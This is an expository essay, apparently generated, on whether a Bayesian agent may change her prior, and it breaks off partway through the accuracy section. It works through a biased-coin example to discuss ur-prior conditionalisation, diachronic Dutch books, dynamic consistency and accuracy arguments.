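# Fixed Priors and Re-selected Priors in Bayesian Reasoning

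## What a prior is and what it would mean to change it

In Bayesian reasoning, a prior is the probability function that an agent starts with and applies her evidence to. She has a degree of belief, or credence, in each proposition she considers, ranging from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Her credences at any one time should obey the laws of probability, and when she learns something she should revise them by a rule called conditionalisation. Statisticians, economists and philosophers of science all use versions of this scheme.

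The rule governs how an agent responds to new evidence but leaves her starting point largely open. Two agents can see the same evidence, follow the rule correctly and still disagree because they began with different priors. An agent may also come to dislike her own prior. Philosophers, decision theorists and economists dispute whether she may then choose a different one, and what she would lose by doing so. The question is difficult partly because "changing one's prior" can refer to several quite different events.

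### A coin that may be biased

Suppose an agent is about to watch some tosses of a coin. She has credence 0.9 that the coin is fair and 0.1 that it is biased to land heads nine times in ten. The coin lands heads three times in a row. How confident should she now be that it is fair?

The answer turns on a conditional probability. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is a ratio:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

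Before the tosses, the agent's probability that the coin is fair and lands heads three times is 0.9 × 0.5³, or 0.1125. Her probability that it is biased and lands heads three times is 0.1 × 0.9³, or 0.0729. Her total probability of three heads is the sum, 0.1854. Dividing 0.1125 by 0.1854 gives about 0.61, her probability that the coin is fair given three heads.

Conditionalisation requires that, when the agent learns E, her new credence in H equal her old credence in H given E. After three heads she should therefore have credence 0.61 that the coin is fair. Meacham's *Understanding Conditionalization* (2015) describes the step as giving E a credence of 1 and renormalising, so that all the credence moves to the possibilities in which E is true and the ratios among them stay the same. Rescorla's *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* quotes an early statement of the rule from a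 paper by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, published in 1931.

An agent who began evenly divided between the two hypotheses would have reached a very different place on the same three tosses.

| Credence that the coin is fair | Before any toss | After one head | After two heads | After three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Even prior | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

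Neither agent has made a mistake. Each head multiplies the odds of "fair" against "biased" by 0.5/0.9, so three heads multiply them by about 0.17, whichever prior the agent holds. Odds of nine to one become roughly one and a half to one, so the first agent still thinks the coin is probably fair. Even odds become about one to six, so the second thinks it is probably biased. The difference comes entirely from their priors, and with enough further tosses their beliefs would come close together.

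### Two senses of "prior"

Writers use the word "prior" in two ways, and Ye distinguishes them in *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors* before arguing about whether priors may change. Sometimes a prior is the credence that an agent held just before a given piece of evidence arrived. The agent in the example then has a new prior before each toss: 0.9 before the first, 0.83 before the second, and 0.74 before the third. These are facts about what she believed at particular moments, and she cannot now alter them, so, as Ye observes, priors in this sense cannot intelligibly change.

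In its other sense, "prior" refers to a standing function that serves as the agent's epistemic standards. Together with her evidence, it determines what she should believe at any time. Philosophers often call it an ur-prior. It need not match any state of mind the agent was ever in. For example, someone who had known about the three heads from the moment she first thought about the coin could still have standards on which, leaving the tosses aside, the coin is very likely fair. A standing function can change, because the agent's standards next year may differ from her standards today. From here on, "prior" means the standing function unless otherwise noted.

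The standing prior contains much more than the figure 0.9. It also determines what the agent should think after heads and then tails, after a hundred heads, and after every other sequence she might see. An agent who replaces 0.9 with 0.5 changes all of those conclusions at once. She could also change her prior but keep the 0.9, for instance by no longer treating the tosses as independent of one another. Her credence before the first toss about whether the coin is fair would then stay the same.

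### Two updating rules and a botched update

Each sense of the word goes with its own version of the updating rule. On the sequential version, the agent works from the credences that she held immediately before the latest piece of evidence:

new credence in H = previous credence in H, given the new evidence.

Ur-prior conditionalisation refers back to the standing function every time:

credence in H at time t = ur-prior in H, given the agent's total evidence at t.

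If an agent starts with her ur-prior, makes no mistakes and forgets nothing, conditionalising on the first toss, then the second, then the third gives the same result as conditionalising once on all three. Readers can check this against the table.

The sequential rule and ur-prior conditionalisation give different results when an agent has made a mistake in updating. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, considers an agent who updates incorrectly on some evidence and then receives more. In the coin example, suppose that the agent sees two heads, which should bring her credence that the coin is fair down to 0.74, but she miscalculates and ends up at 0.5. The coin then lands heads a third time. Under the sequential rule she should start from the 0.5 she now holds, which gives 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. Under ur-prior conditionalisation she should go back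 to the original 0.9 and apply all three heads, which gives 0.61. The second result seems better to Meacham, since an agent who has made a mistake should presumably correct it rather than build on it.

Other readings of conditionalisation do no better with the case. One requires the agent's current credences to fit her credences at every earlier time, given what she has learned since. She would then have to hold both 0.61, calculated from her original credences, and 0.36, calculated from her credences after the botched update, which is impossible. Another, the wide-scope reading, forbids the combination of having certain earlier credences, receiving certain evidence and failing to update accordingly. (On the narrow-scope reading, the earlier credences and the evidence create an outright duty to hold the new ones.) The wide-scope reading produces no contradiction, but the agent can now comply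 with it for the latest toss only by moving to 0.36, because it is too late to avoid the earlier mistake.

A defender of ordinary conditionalisation may reply that it was never a rule for people who make calculation errors. Meacham takes this view in his 2015 paper. Following the philosopher David Christensen, he treats conditionalisation as an ideal, like a description of perfect play in chess, and argues that any attempt to adapt it to agents with limited powers soon makes it far more complicated. This view is reasonable, but an agent who has already made an error still has to believe something about the coin, and a description of agents who never make errors is of little use to her. Ur-prior conditionalisation does give her an answer, as long as there is a function for her to go back to.

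### De Finetti on what experience can correct

Going back to 0.9 to repair a slip does not change the prior, and neither does ordinary learning. The classic statement of the point about learning comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who took probabilities to be the coherent opinions of some person. In *La prévision*, de Finetti (1937) argued that observation never corrects the initial opinion. On his account, the agent keeps the same probability function throughout. She first uses it to find the probability of an event, and later to find the probability of that event given what she has observed. He therefore rejected the common view that experience refutes people's first estimate of a probability and that they replace it with a better one.

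In the coin example, the agent's credence that the next toss will land heads is 0.54 before any tosses and about 0.66 after three heads. For de Finetti, both numbers belong to the same opinion, so the change does not show that 0.54 was too low. Before the first toss, the agent already had a probability of 0.66 for a fourth head given three earlier ones, and in moving to 0.66 she keeps the view she started with. The same holds for the agent with the even prior, who moves from 0.70 to 0.84. The three heads refute neither prior, because each already determined how the agent would respond to three heads, three tails, or anything else she thought possible.

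This claim is about the effect of observation, and it nearly follows from how conditionalisation works. It implies that an agent who gives up her prior because of the data is not conditionalising on the data, but not that she may never give it up. Someone could fully accept de Finetti's account of learning and still hold that there are grounds for changing a prior that an account of learning does not cover.

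### What sort of thing could change

Whether the standing prior can change depends on what it is, and Meacham finds three accounts in the literature. The simplest identifies it with the agent's credences at the beginning of her life as a believer, which are as fixed as the rest of her past. The second requires only that some function, when conditioned on her evidence at each time, yields her credences at that time. Such a function is not a feature of her mind. If one function has to fit her whole life as a believer, it cannot change by definition, and an agent whose credences stop fitting any single function has no standing prior. This account also doesn't help with the botched update, because once the agent has held the wrong credences, no single function fits her history, and nothing she does afterwards can change that.

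On the remaining account, the ur-prior represents the agent's evidential standards at a time, roughly what she finds plausible before taking any evidence into account. These standards depend on her state of mind at that time, so they can change. Of the three accounts, only this one allows re-selection, which means replacing one prior with another in some way other than conditionalising.

Evidential standards might be the agent's dispositions to form credences in response to evidence. Meacham points out that the rule then risks becoming empty, because an agent who believes whatever she is disposed to believe satisfies it automatically, unless one adds independent constraints on which dispositions are rational. The standards might instead be her beliefs about what she ought to believe on various bodies of evidence, or her intentions about what to believe. Her credences can then differ from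 her standards, as they must if she can be described as falling short of them. Meacham regards a version with added constraints as the most promising of those he considers. He concedes that it contains no norm for changes in the standards themselves, since it relates today's credences to today's standards and does not specify whether those standards should resemble yesterday's.

That silence bears on the shortest argument against changing priors, which is that an agent who has learned nothing should conditionalise on a tautology, and doing so leaves her credences unchanged. Ye, who cites Meacham's earlier work for the argument, replies that it succeeds for some formulations of conditionalisation but fails for others, including the wide-scope one. The argument also fails for ur-prior conditionalisation with changeable standards. If the agent's standards have changed, the same rule that used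 to require 0.61 now requires a different value, even though no coin has been tossed in the meantime. A case for the fixed prior therefore needs a further premise about why standards should stay fixed.

### Four kinds of change

If an agent's credences change and new evidence does not explain the change, at least four things may have happened.

She may have repaired a mistake. In the botched update, the mistake was in the calculation, and she could correct it by starting again from her prior. But the prior can also be mistaken. Many Bayesians accept the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, according to which an agent's credence in an outcome should match what she takes its chance to be. Meacham describes an agent who is certain of a theory that puts the chance of some event at 0.5 but whose credence in the event is 0.25. If she conditionalises on evidence that leaves the chance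 at 0.5, she may keep the 0.25 credence indefinitely. To correct this, she has to change her prior, and the natural proposal is that she should use the closest acceptable one.

Even this modest proposal has a problem when two acceptable functions are equally close. If the agent need only match one of them at each moment, she may switch back and forth for no reason. Requiring her to match the same one at all times prevents this, but after a single lapse she can never comply, and the rule can no longer guide her in correcting the mistake. The remaining option is to specify in advance which of the two she must use, but it is hard to see what would justify the choice. Meacham doesn't settle which of these options is right. The problem suggests how hard it is to write a rule that lets an agent correct her starting point but also keeps her from changing it arbitrarily.

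An agent might also revise a standard without having made a mistake. In Meacham's example, two theories fit the available evidence equally well, but one is simpler and the other more unified. An agent who used to care most about simplicity comes to think that unification matters more, and shifts her credence towards the second theory. She has no new evidence, so conditionalisation forbids the shift. Whether it can be rational depends in part on permissivism, the view that one body of evidence can allow more than one rational credence. Under the opposite view, uniqueness, each body of evidence allows exactly one, so at most one of her two sets of standards was acceptable and any justified change between them corrects a mistake. The philosopher Isaac Levi called these standards confirmational commitments and treated their revision as a topic in its own right.

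A prior can also change by gaining a hypothesis. Philosophers call this awareness growth when the agent had given the hypothesis no credence because she had never thought of it. In Meacham's example, an agent has credence 0.4 in one theory and 0.6 in another, and then hears of a third that is incompatible with both. Her credences already add up to 1, so she can give the third theory some credence only by lowering her total credence in the first two. Conditionalisation cannot do this, because she is certain that one of the first two is true, and conditionalisation never lowers a credence of 1. The agent with the coin would be in the same position if somebody mentioned that it might have heads on both sides.

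Finally, credences can drift, which means they change neither in response to evidence nor by the agent's choice. Rescorla's examples are a bump on the head and a mind-altering pill, either of which might cause someone to believe she is an architect. He argues that conditionalisation must be stated in causal terms, and he limits the rule to cases in which the agent's new certainty in some proposition causes the whole change in her other credences. The rule therefore doesn't cover a bump on the head that directly changes many credences. Drift can affect the standing prior as well as current credences. Suppose a blow moves the agent's credence from 0.61 to 0.4. If her standards are just her dispositions, the blow may also have given her new standards that fit 0.4. An account on which her standards are her considered views about what she ought to believe does better here, because she may still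 hold those views after the blow, and they may count against 0.4. Any account that allows priors to change must distinguish changes the agent makes from changes that happen to her.

One departure from the simple rule fits none of these headings. Evidence is sometimes uncertain, as when the agent sees the first toss in poor light and becomes only 80 per cent confident that it landed heads. The usual treatment, devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is to average the credence she would have if she were certain of heads (0.83) and the credence she would have if she were certain of tails (0.98), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives about 0.86. Her conditional credences stay the same, so she is still learning under the old prior.

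An observer may find it hard to tell which kind of change has taken place. An agent whose credence is 0.5 after two heads may have started from a prior of 0.9 and updated incorrectly, or she may have deliberately adopted a prior of about 0.76 and updated correctly. In either case, updating sequentially on a third head would take her to 0.36. She should correct this to 0.61 if she made the updating error, but she has nothing to correct if she adopted the new prior.

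### Replaying the evidence or starting afresh

An agent who decides on a new prior can apply it in two ways, with very different results. Suppose the original agent, whose credence that the coin is fair is 0.61 after three heads, now thinks she should have started at 0.5. If she re-selects, she replaces the 0.9 in her standing prior with 0.5 and updates the new prior on all three heads, which gives her a credence of 0.15. Alternatively, she may set her current credence to 0.5 and update from there.

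The gap remains after a fourth head, with the agent who replayed her evidence at about 0.09 and the agent who started afresh at 0.36. The second agent may think she has become neutral about the coin, but she adopted her credence of 0.5 after seeing three heads, and she would have needed a prior of about 0.85 to reach it by updating on them. Her standing prior has therefore moved only from 0.9 to about 0.85. She became neutral about the coin given the first three tosses, which is different from starting out neutral.

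Ur-prior conditionalisation requires the agent to replay her evidence, because it sets today's credences by applying today's standards to all the evidence she now has. In practice, she needs a record of that evidence. For the coin, the number of heads and tails is enough. A scientist who changes her mind about the value of simplicity halfway through her career would have to reconsider a great many results. She would remember many of them only as conclusions she drew under her old standards, and she could not replay evidence she had lost altogether.

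She must also make sure the new prior does not already contain the evidence. Suppose the agent adopts 0.61 as her new prior because she reached it after seeing three heads, and then updates on those same three heads again. She arrives at about 0.21 because she has counted every toss twice.

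## The argument from betting losses and dynamic consistency

An agent with a prior of 0.9 that a coin is fair has a credence of 0.61 after seeing three heads. If she then changes her prior to 0.5 and redoes the update, her credence falls to 0.15. The best-known argument against such a switch is that if she decides before the first toss to switch after three heads, a bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her a series of bets that each look fair to her at the time but together lose her money however the coin lands.

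A set of bets like this is a Dutch book. Ramsey and de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that an agent's credences at any one time should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that the coin is fair and 0.6 that it is biased. She will pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it is fair and 60p for one that returns £1 if it is biased, so she spends £1.20 and gets back £1. David Lewis extended the method to changes of credence by using a diachronic Dutch book, in which the bets are made at different times. As Rescorla recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Lewis proved that in certain natural learning situations, an agent who follows any updating rule other than conditionalisation is vulnerable to such a book. Paul Teller publicised the proof in 1973, crediting Lewis.

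### Lewis's bets on the coin

The argument starts with an agent who has settled, before the first toss, what credence she will adopt in response to each thing she might learn. In at least one case, her plan departs from conditionalisation. In the example, she plans to adopt the even prior if the coin lands heads three times, and otherwise to conditionalise. The bookmaker knows her plan, but he knows nothing about the coin that she does not. This restriction matters because anyone can lose money to a bookmaker with inside information, and such losses would show nothing about the agent's credences.

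The argument also assumes that she will trade at the prices her credences make fair. If her credence in a proposition is 0.61, she will pay 61p for a bet that returns £1 if the proposition is true, or sell that bet for 61p. This is an idealisation, because real people may dislike gambling or care about more than the expected return, but it is fairly harmless when the stakes are small.

The bookmaker makes two offers before the first toss. One is a conditional bet on "fair", which costs her about 61p. If any of the three tosses lands tails, he refunds her money. If all three land heads, the bet stands, and she gets £1 if the coin is fair. Her credences before the tosses already make this a fair price, because the conditional bet is equivalent to a pair of ordinary ones. The first pays £1 if the coin is fair and lands heads three times, which is worth 11.3p to her. The second pays 60.7p if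 at least one toss lands tails, which is worth 49.4p. Together they cost 60.7p. The only extra assumption is that two bets she finds fair separately are also fair as a pair.

He also offers her a side bet that pays 46p if the coin lands heads three times. Her credence in three heads is 0.1854, so she will pay 8.5p for it.

If three heads do come up, the bookmaker returns. Following her plan, she now assigns probability 0.15 to the coin being fair, so for 15p she will sell him a bet that pays £1 if it is. This cancels the bet she bought earlier, because if the coin is fair, she collects £1 on one bet and pays out £1 on the other.

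| | Three heads | At least one tail |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet on "fair" | Pays 61p | Pays 61p and gets it back |
| Sale of a bet on "fair" | Receives 15p | No sale |
| Side bet on three heads | Pays 8.5p, receives 46p | Pays 8.5p |
| Total | Loses 8.5p | Loses 8.5p |

The general formula for the loss is

stake × (gap between the conditional credence and the planned credence) × (credence in the triggering event).

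Here that is £1 × 0.46 × 0.185. If the agent planned to end up above 0.61, the bookmaker would reverse the two bets on "fair", buying from her first and selling back to her later, but he would still sell her a side bet on three heads. With a planned credence of 0.80, for example, she would lose 19p on the bets on "fair" after three heads. She would also pay 3.5p for a side bet that pays 19p on three heads, so she would lose 3.5p overall in every case. For a given stake, the loss shrinks as the triggering event becomes less probable, so an agent who would give up a prior only after something very unlikely had happened would lose little.

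No set of bets can guarantee a loss for an agent who plans to conditionalise, so the argument distinguishes her from an agent who plans not to. Each bet she accepts before the tosses has an expected value of zero by her original credences. So does each bet she would accept later, because its price equals her original credence given what she has learned. The whole set therefore has an expected value of zero, whereas a set that guaranteed a loss would have a negative expected value.

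Its last premise is that accepting a sure loss in this way is a sign of irrationality. The usual defence is that the loss only reveals a conflict in the agent's attitudes, which exists whether or not she meets a bookmaker. Before the tosses, she regards 61p as the fair price for a bet on "fair" if three heads come up, but her plan commits her to a fair price of 15p for the same bet in the same circumstances.

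Lewis's bets also guarantee a loss only if the agent's evidence is true. Suppose the third toss lands tails but she misreads it as heads. The bookmaker refunds the conditional bet and she loses the 8.5p she paid for the side bet, but because she is certain of three heads, she still sells a bet on "fair" for 15p. If the coin is biased, she pays nothing out on that bet and ends about 6p ahead. Rescorla raised this problem for the familiar Dutch book arguments, and in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) he proved a version of Lewis's theorem for evidence that may be false, so the planner cannot avoid the argument by appealing to fallible evidence.

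### Dynamic consistency and consequentialism

Economists derive the same rule from conditions on an agent's preferences, without a bookmaker. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva 2010) gives a standard version. The agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. She has one ranking of acts before she learns anything, and another for each event A that she might learn. Ortoleva assumes that she always maximises expected utility and that information does not change her tastes. Two axioms connect the rankings.

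Consequentialism: if two acts have the same consequences in every state in A, then an agent who has learned A is indifferent between them.

Let A be any event to which the agent gave positive probability, and let f and g be any acts. Dynamic consistency requires that she rank f at least as high as g after learning A exactly when she ranked "f if A, and g otherwise" at least as high as g before learning it.

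Consequentialism means, in effect, that the agent believes the information she receives. Dynamic consistency means that learning A does not change how she ranks two acts that differ only if A occurs.

Bayes' rule follows in a few steps. Let P be her probability function before she learns A, let Q be her probability function afterwards, and let u be her utility function. By consequentialism, Q gives no weight to states outside A, since otherwise a difference in consequences there would still matter to her. After learning A, she therefore ranks f at least as high as g when

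the sum, over states s in A, of Q(s) × [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))] is at least 0.

Beforehand, she compares two acts that are identical outside A. The terms for those states cancel, and she ranks "f if A, and g otherwise" at least as high as g when

the sum, over states s in A, of P(s) × [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))] is at least 0.

Dynamic consistency requires these two conditions to agree for every choice of f and g. They can do so only if Q is proportional to P within A. Since the values of Q must add up to 1, Q(s) must equal P(s)/P(A), which is conditionalisation.

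The agent who plans to re-select satisfies consequentialism, because she updates her new prior on all three heads and fully accepts that they occurred. But she violates dynamic consistency. Suppose that after three heads she will choose between a bet that pays £1 if the coin is fair and 40p in cash. Before the tosses, she values a ticket that pays £1 if there are three heads and the coin is fair at 11.3p, and one that pays 40p if there are three heads at 7.4p. She therefore wants her later self to choose the bet. But after re-selecting, her credence that the coin is fair will be only 0.15, so she will take the cash. Before the tosses, she would pay up to nearly 4p to commit herself to the bet, even if no bookmaker knew of her plan.

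The result holds without assuming from the start that the agent maximises expected utility. In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, Epstein and Le Breton (1993) used the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms without his sure-thing principle, the requirement that a preference between two acts should not depend on the states where both have the same outcome. They showed that an agent who satisfies the remaining axioms and is dynamically consistent must update by Bayes' rule.

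A related result covers an agent who has a set of priors and prefers one act to another only when every prior in the set agrees. For her, dynamic consistency corresponds to updating every prior in the set separately. According to *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019), economists had earlier discussed this equivalence as a kind of "folk theorem". An agent who began with both 0.9 and 0.5 would have to hold both 0.61 and 0.15 after three heads, and she could not drop one merely because she had come to like the other better.

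Ortoleva points out that dynamic consistency does not constrain how an agent responds to an event she had given probability zero. He also cites experiments in which people violate it, especially after news they had thought improbable, and he proposes a different axiom partly for this reason. The experiments are evidence against dynamic consistency as a description of behaviour, but they do not by themselves establish whether the people in them were reasoning well.

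An agent might try to avoid the loss by thinking ahead. *Non-Bayesian updating* (Epstein, Noor and Sandroni) models an agent who departs from Bayes' rule but anticipates this when she plans. If the agent with the coin had the same foresight, she would see that after three heads she will sell for 15p what she is about to buy for 61p. She could then turn down the conditional bet, and the bookmaker would get nothing.

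Looking ahead in this way lets her avoid the certain loss, but it also makes her refuse bets that she considers good, because she does not trust her later self to handle them well. Suppose the bookmaker offers her the same conditional bet for 50p. By her present credences, the bet has an expected gain of about 2p. She still has to refuse it, because she expects to sell it later at a loss.

### An agent who has no plan

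The philosopher Bas van Fraassen accepts much of Lewis's argument. He holds that an agent who follows a rule for revising her opinions should conditionalise, but that she can be rational without following any rule. In *Conditionalization, A New Argument For*, he defends conditionalising as the correct procedure under special conditions, which scientific experiments can meet but which he calls "hardly universal".

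The bookmaker's position illustrates his objection. Unless the agent has planned to re-select, the bookmaker is gambling on her behaviour. Suppose he sells her the conditional bet and the side bet, hoping that she will re-select after three heads, but she has made no plan to do so and keeps her prior. The lowest price at which he can then buy back the bet on "fair" is 61p, so she breaks even on it. She also collects 46p on the side bet, for which she paid 8.5p, so he loses 37.5p to her.

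The bookmaker might still be able to exploit the agent if she has opinions about her own future. Suppose she has no plan but gives credence 0.1 to switching priors if she sees three heads, and thinks the switch would give her no information about the coin. He can then make both of his opening bets depend on "three heads and I switch", to which she gives a probability of about 0.0185. By the same arithmetic as before, she is certain to lose about 0.85p. Van Fraassen devised a Dutch book of this type to defend Reflection, the principle that present credence should equal the expected value of one's future credence.

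The agent need not accept both suppositions. She may have no settled credence about whether she will switch, so such bets would have no fair price for her. Or she may trust her later judgement and think that she would switch after three heads only for a good reason. Her credence that the coin is fair, given three heads and a switch, might then already be 0.15, and the gap would disappear. The Dutch book therefore works only against an agent who assigns a definite probability to changing her prior and regards the change as uninformative.

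In *A Note on Deterministic Updating and van Fraassen's symmetry argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew refers to his related complaint, made elsewhere, that the pragmatic and epistemic arguments for Bayesian updating assume without warrant that an updating plan is deterministic. A deterministic plan fixes exactly one response to each body of evidence. The agent's plan might instead allow two responses to three heads, such as keeping her prior or adopting the even one. If the bookmaker cannot bet on which she will choose, he faces the same difficulty as before, because he will lose money if she keeps her prior.

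Van Fraassen's objection exposes a gap in Lewis's argument. Before the tosses, the agent's credence of 0.61 in "fair" given three heads is one of her present opinions, and it sets the prices at which she will make conditional bets today. Lewis's argument shows that if she also has a plan for her later credence, the plan should give the same figure, but it does not show that she must have such a plan. She can therefore protect herself by leaving her later credence undecided, although this may seem odd.

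### Two people with different credences

Christensen objects to the premise that a sure loss is a sign of irrationality. Suppose a wife has credence 0.9 that the coin is fair, while her husband has credence 0.5. A bookmaker sells the wife a £1 bet on "fair" for 90p and buys the same bet from the husband for 50p. If the coin is fair, the husband pays out the £1 that the wife collects, and if it is biased, no one collects anything. The couple lose 40p in either case, but nobody would conclude that one of them is irrational or that rationality requires them to agree about the coin.

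The same thing can happen over time. If the wife takes the two opening bets and, after three heads, the husband sells the bookmaker a bet on "fair" at the 15p that his prior requires, the couple lose 8.5p, as in the table above, even though each of them has conditionalised perfectly. The bookmaker has profited from a difference between two sets of credences, and Christensen asks why such a difference should be any worse when both sets belong to one person at different times.

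The planner differs from the husband and wife because she has both prices in mind at once. When she buys the conditional bet at 61p, she already intends to sell at 15p, so the conflict lies within a single state of mind. The husband and wife have no such joint state of mind. It is not enough to say that the planner's losses all fall on one person, since a couple may share a bank account. The appeal to a single state of mind saves Lewis's argument against the planner, but it makes her plan the source of the problem. An agent who had no plan before the tosses and holds a different prior after them is still comparable to the couple.

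Some philosophers would take the comparison further. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends the view that, when we evaluate rationality, the stages of one person's life are related much as different people are. But one can accept Christensen's point without accepting Hedden's view, because Christensen's point requires only that the bookmaker's profit does not by itself prove a fault.

### Foreseen impairment

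In other cases, a single agent expects her own credences to change for the worse. The philosopher William Talbott considered someone who is certain tonight that he had spaghetti for dinner, but knows that he will have forgotten in a year. His credence will then reflect how often he eats spaghetti, say one night in ten. Tonight a bookmaker can sell him, for £1, a bet that pays £1 if he had spaghetti, and then buy it back in a year for 10p. The diner is certain to lose 90p, and the bookmaker needs only what the diner himself knows tonight. Yet neither his certainty tonight nor his forgetting is irrational.

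We can construct a similar case with the coin. Suppose the agent intends to conditionalise but knows that somebody will slip her a pill if there are three heads, and that the pill will leave her with credence 0.15 that the coin is fair. The bookmaker can offer her the same bets that he would offer the planner, and if she takes them she will lose the same 8.5p. If this loss shows that the planner is irrational, it also appears to show that the agent is irrational, even though she has no control over the change in her credences.

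Van Fraassen (1995) knew of such cases and observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that his judgement would fail when he heard the sirens. He answered his critics with an argument that does not rely on Dutch books.

Others have tried to keep Lewis's argument while setting such cases aside. The philosopher Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence in the agent's attitudes from those that reveal only her doubts about herself, and argues that it matters little whether the bets come all at once or at different times. The agent who expects the pill doubts her future reliability, with good reason. Briggs proposed a "suppositional test" to separate the two kinds of book, intending it to uphold Lewis's argument for conditionalisation while dismissing the one for Reflection.

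In *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, Anna Mahtani argues that the test sets the standard for coherence too high and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. In *Dutch books coherence and logical consistency*, she points out that unwelcome Dutch books also arise without any change over time. One seems to show that a coherent agent must have perfect access to her own credences. For example, if an agent's credence in some proposition is x but she is only 50 per cent sure that it is x, she will sell for 50p a bet that pays £1 if it is x, and she is certain to lose 50p. Mahtani suggests that a book should count against an agent only if the bets would produce a loss under every interpretation of the claims involved, just as inconsistent sentences cannot all be true under any interpretation. By that standard, the arguments for the probability axioms succeed and the argument for Reflection fails.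 She leaves open whether any Dutch book supports conditionalisation.

There is no agreed test, then, for when a loss spread over time counts against an agent. But one difference between the planner and the agent who expects the pill matters for re-selection. The planner endorses the change and regards both 61p now and 15p later as the right response to the same three heads. The other agent thinks only 61p is right and expects to be unable to act on that view, so she has good reason to refuse the opening bets or to ask a friend to manage her money until the pill wears off. The planner could take the same precautions, but she would be protecting herself from a judgement she claims to approve of.

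### Planned and unplanned re-selection

Suppose the agent comes to believe, before any toss, that 0.5 is a better starting point than 0.9. If she switches immediately, her credence in "fair" given three heads becomes 0.15. She will no longer pay 61p for the conditional bet, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. Lewis's argument applies to her only if she keeps betting according to 0.9 while intending to adopt 0.5 if three heads come up. That plan is hard to defend, since she intends three heads to lower her confidence by more than her present standards allow. If she believes that three heads would justify a credence of 0.15, her conditional credence should already be 0.15.

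The argument is much weaker against a change she did not plan. Suppose she intends to conditionalise, sees three heads, and only then becomes convinced by some consideration about priors that she should have started at 0.5. Her earlier bets may now turn out badly, as they may for anybody who changes her mind. But no one could have arranged a certain loss for her in advance using only what she knew. Lewis's theorem is about plans for updating, and it supports the plan she had. The argument would need a further premise to show that she must also stick to that plan.

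Dynamic consistency can supply that premise only by assuming that she should keep her old standards. If the axiom applies to the preferences she actually has before and after the tosses, it rules out the unplanned switch too, because she used to prefer the bet on "fair" to 40p in cash, should three heads come up, and now prefers the cash. But someone who thinks that priors may change has no reason to accept the axiom on this reading. The strongest reasons for accepting it, such as the 4p she would pay to bind herself, apply to an agent who can foresee the conflict. In Ortoleva's model she has a ranking for every event she might learn, although she will actually learn only one. It is natural to take the full set of rankings as her plans or dispositions at the outset, and the axiom then counts against the same agent as Lewis's bets do.

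Many real agents fall in between. A scientist may expect to revise her standards during her career without knowing when or in which direction. A bookmaker could exploit this only by betting on particular revisions, and only if she assigned them definite probabilities and considered them uninformative about the hypotheses in question. The more precisely she can predict a revision, the harder it is for her to explain why she has not already made it.

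## The argument from accuracy

A bookmaker can arrange a sure loss for an agent who plans to change her prior, but not for one who changes it without having planned to. The argument from accuracy, if it works, applies to both. It assumes that the agent wants only to have credences as close to the truth as possible. She has to judge any alternative prior by her current credences, and on the usual measures of accuracy she will always expect those credences to be the most accurate. Ye considers this the most important argument for keeping a prior fixed, but rejects its conclusion.

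### The Brier score and strict propriety

The best-known measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which came out of weather forecasting. For each possibility, it takes the difference between the agent's credence and the truth value, which is 1 for the possibility that is actual and 0 for the others. It squares the differences and adds them up:

penalty = sum, over the possibilities, of (credence − truth value)².

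Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 that the coin is fair and 0.1 that it is biased. Her penalty is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, if the coin is fair, and 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62, if it is biased. If she instead had credence 0.5 in each, her penalty would be 0.50 either way. She does not know whether the coin is fair, so she can only compare expected penalties, weighting the penalty in each case by her credence in that case.

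| | Penalty if fair | Penalty if biased | Expected penalty, judged from 0.9 | Expected penalty, judged from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Credence of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An agent with the prior of 0.9 expects to do worse by moving to 0.5, and an agent with the even prior expects to do worse by moving to 0.9. The same is true of every other pair of values. If p is the agent's own credence that the coin is fair and x is the credence she is assessing, then

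expected penalty of x = 2p(1 − p) + 2(x − p)².

Her choice of x affects only the second term, which is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise. A measure of accuracy is strictly proper if it always has this feature, meaning that when expected accuracy is calculated with any probability function, that function's own expected accuracy is higher than that of every other credence function.

Some natural measures of accuracy are not strictly proper. Suppose the penalty were the sum of the absolute differences between credences and truth values, without squaring. An agent with a credence of 0.9 that the coin is fair would then expect a penalty of 0.36 from keeping that credence, but only 0.20 from becoming certain that the coin is fair. The agent would therefore have a reason to become certain before anyone had tossed the coin.

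With a strictly proper measure, the argument applies whether or not the agent planned the switch. For example, she might think of switching to the even prior only after seeing three heads. Her credence is then 0.61, and replaying the tosses from the even prior would lower it to 0.15. Her expected penalty, calculated from her current credence, is 0.48 if she stays and 0.90 if she switches.

### Lewis on immodesty

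David Lewis put forward the central idea in 1971 in *Immodest Inductive Methods*. He considered someone choosing an inductive method, a systematic way of letting evidence govern degrees of belief. Such a method does the same job as a standing prior. It can be used to estimate anything, including the accuracy of inductive methods, and Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate.

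Anyone who trusts a method that fails this test has a reason to stop trusting it. Lewis compared such a method to a consumer magazine that rates a competing magazine as the better buy. A reader who trusts the first magazine should take its advice and switch to the second. Immodesty is therefore a "necessary condition for stable trust", but not a sufficient one. To show this, Lewis borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

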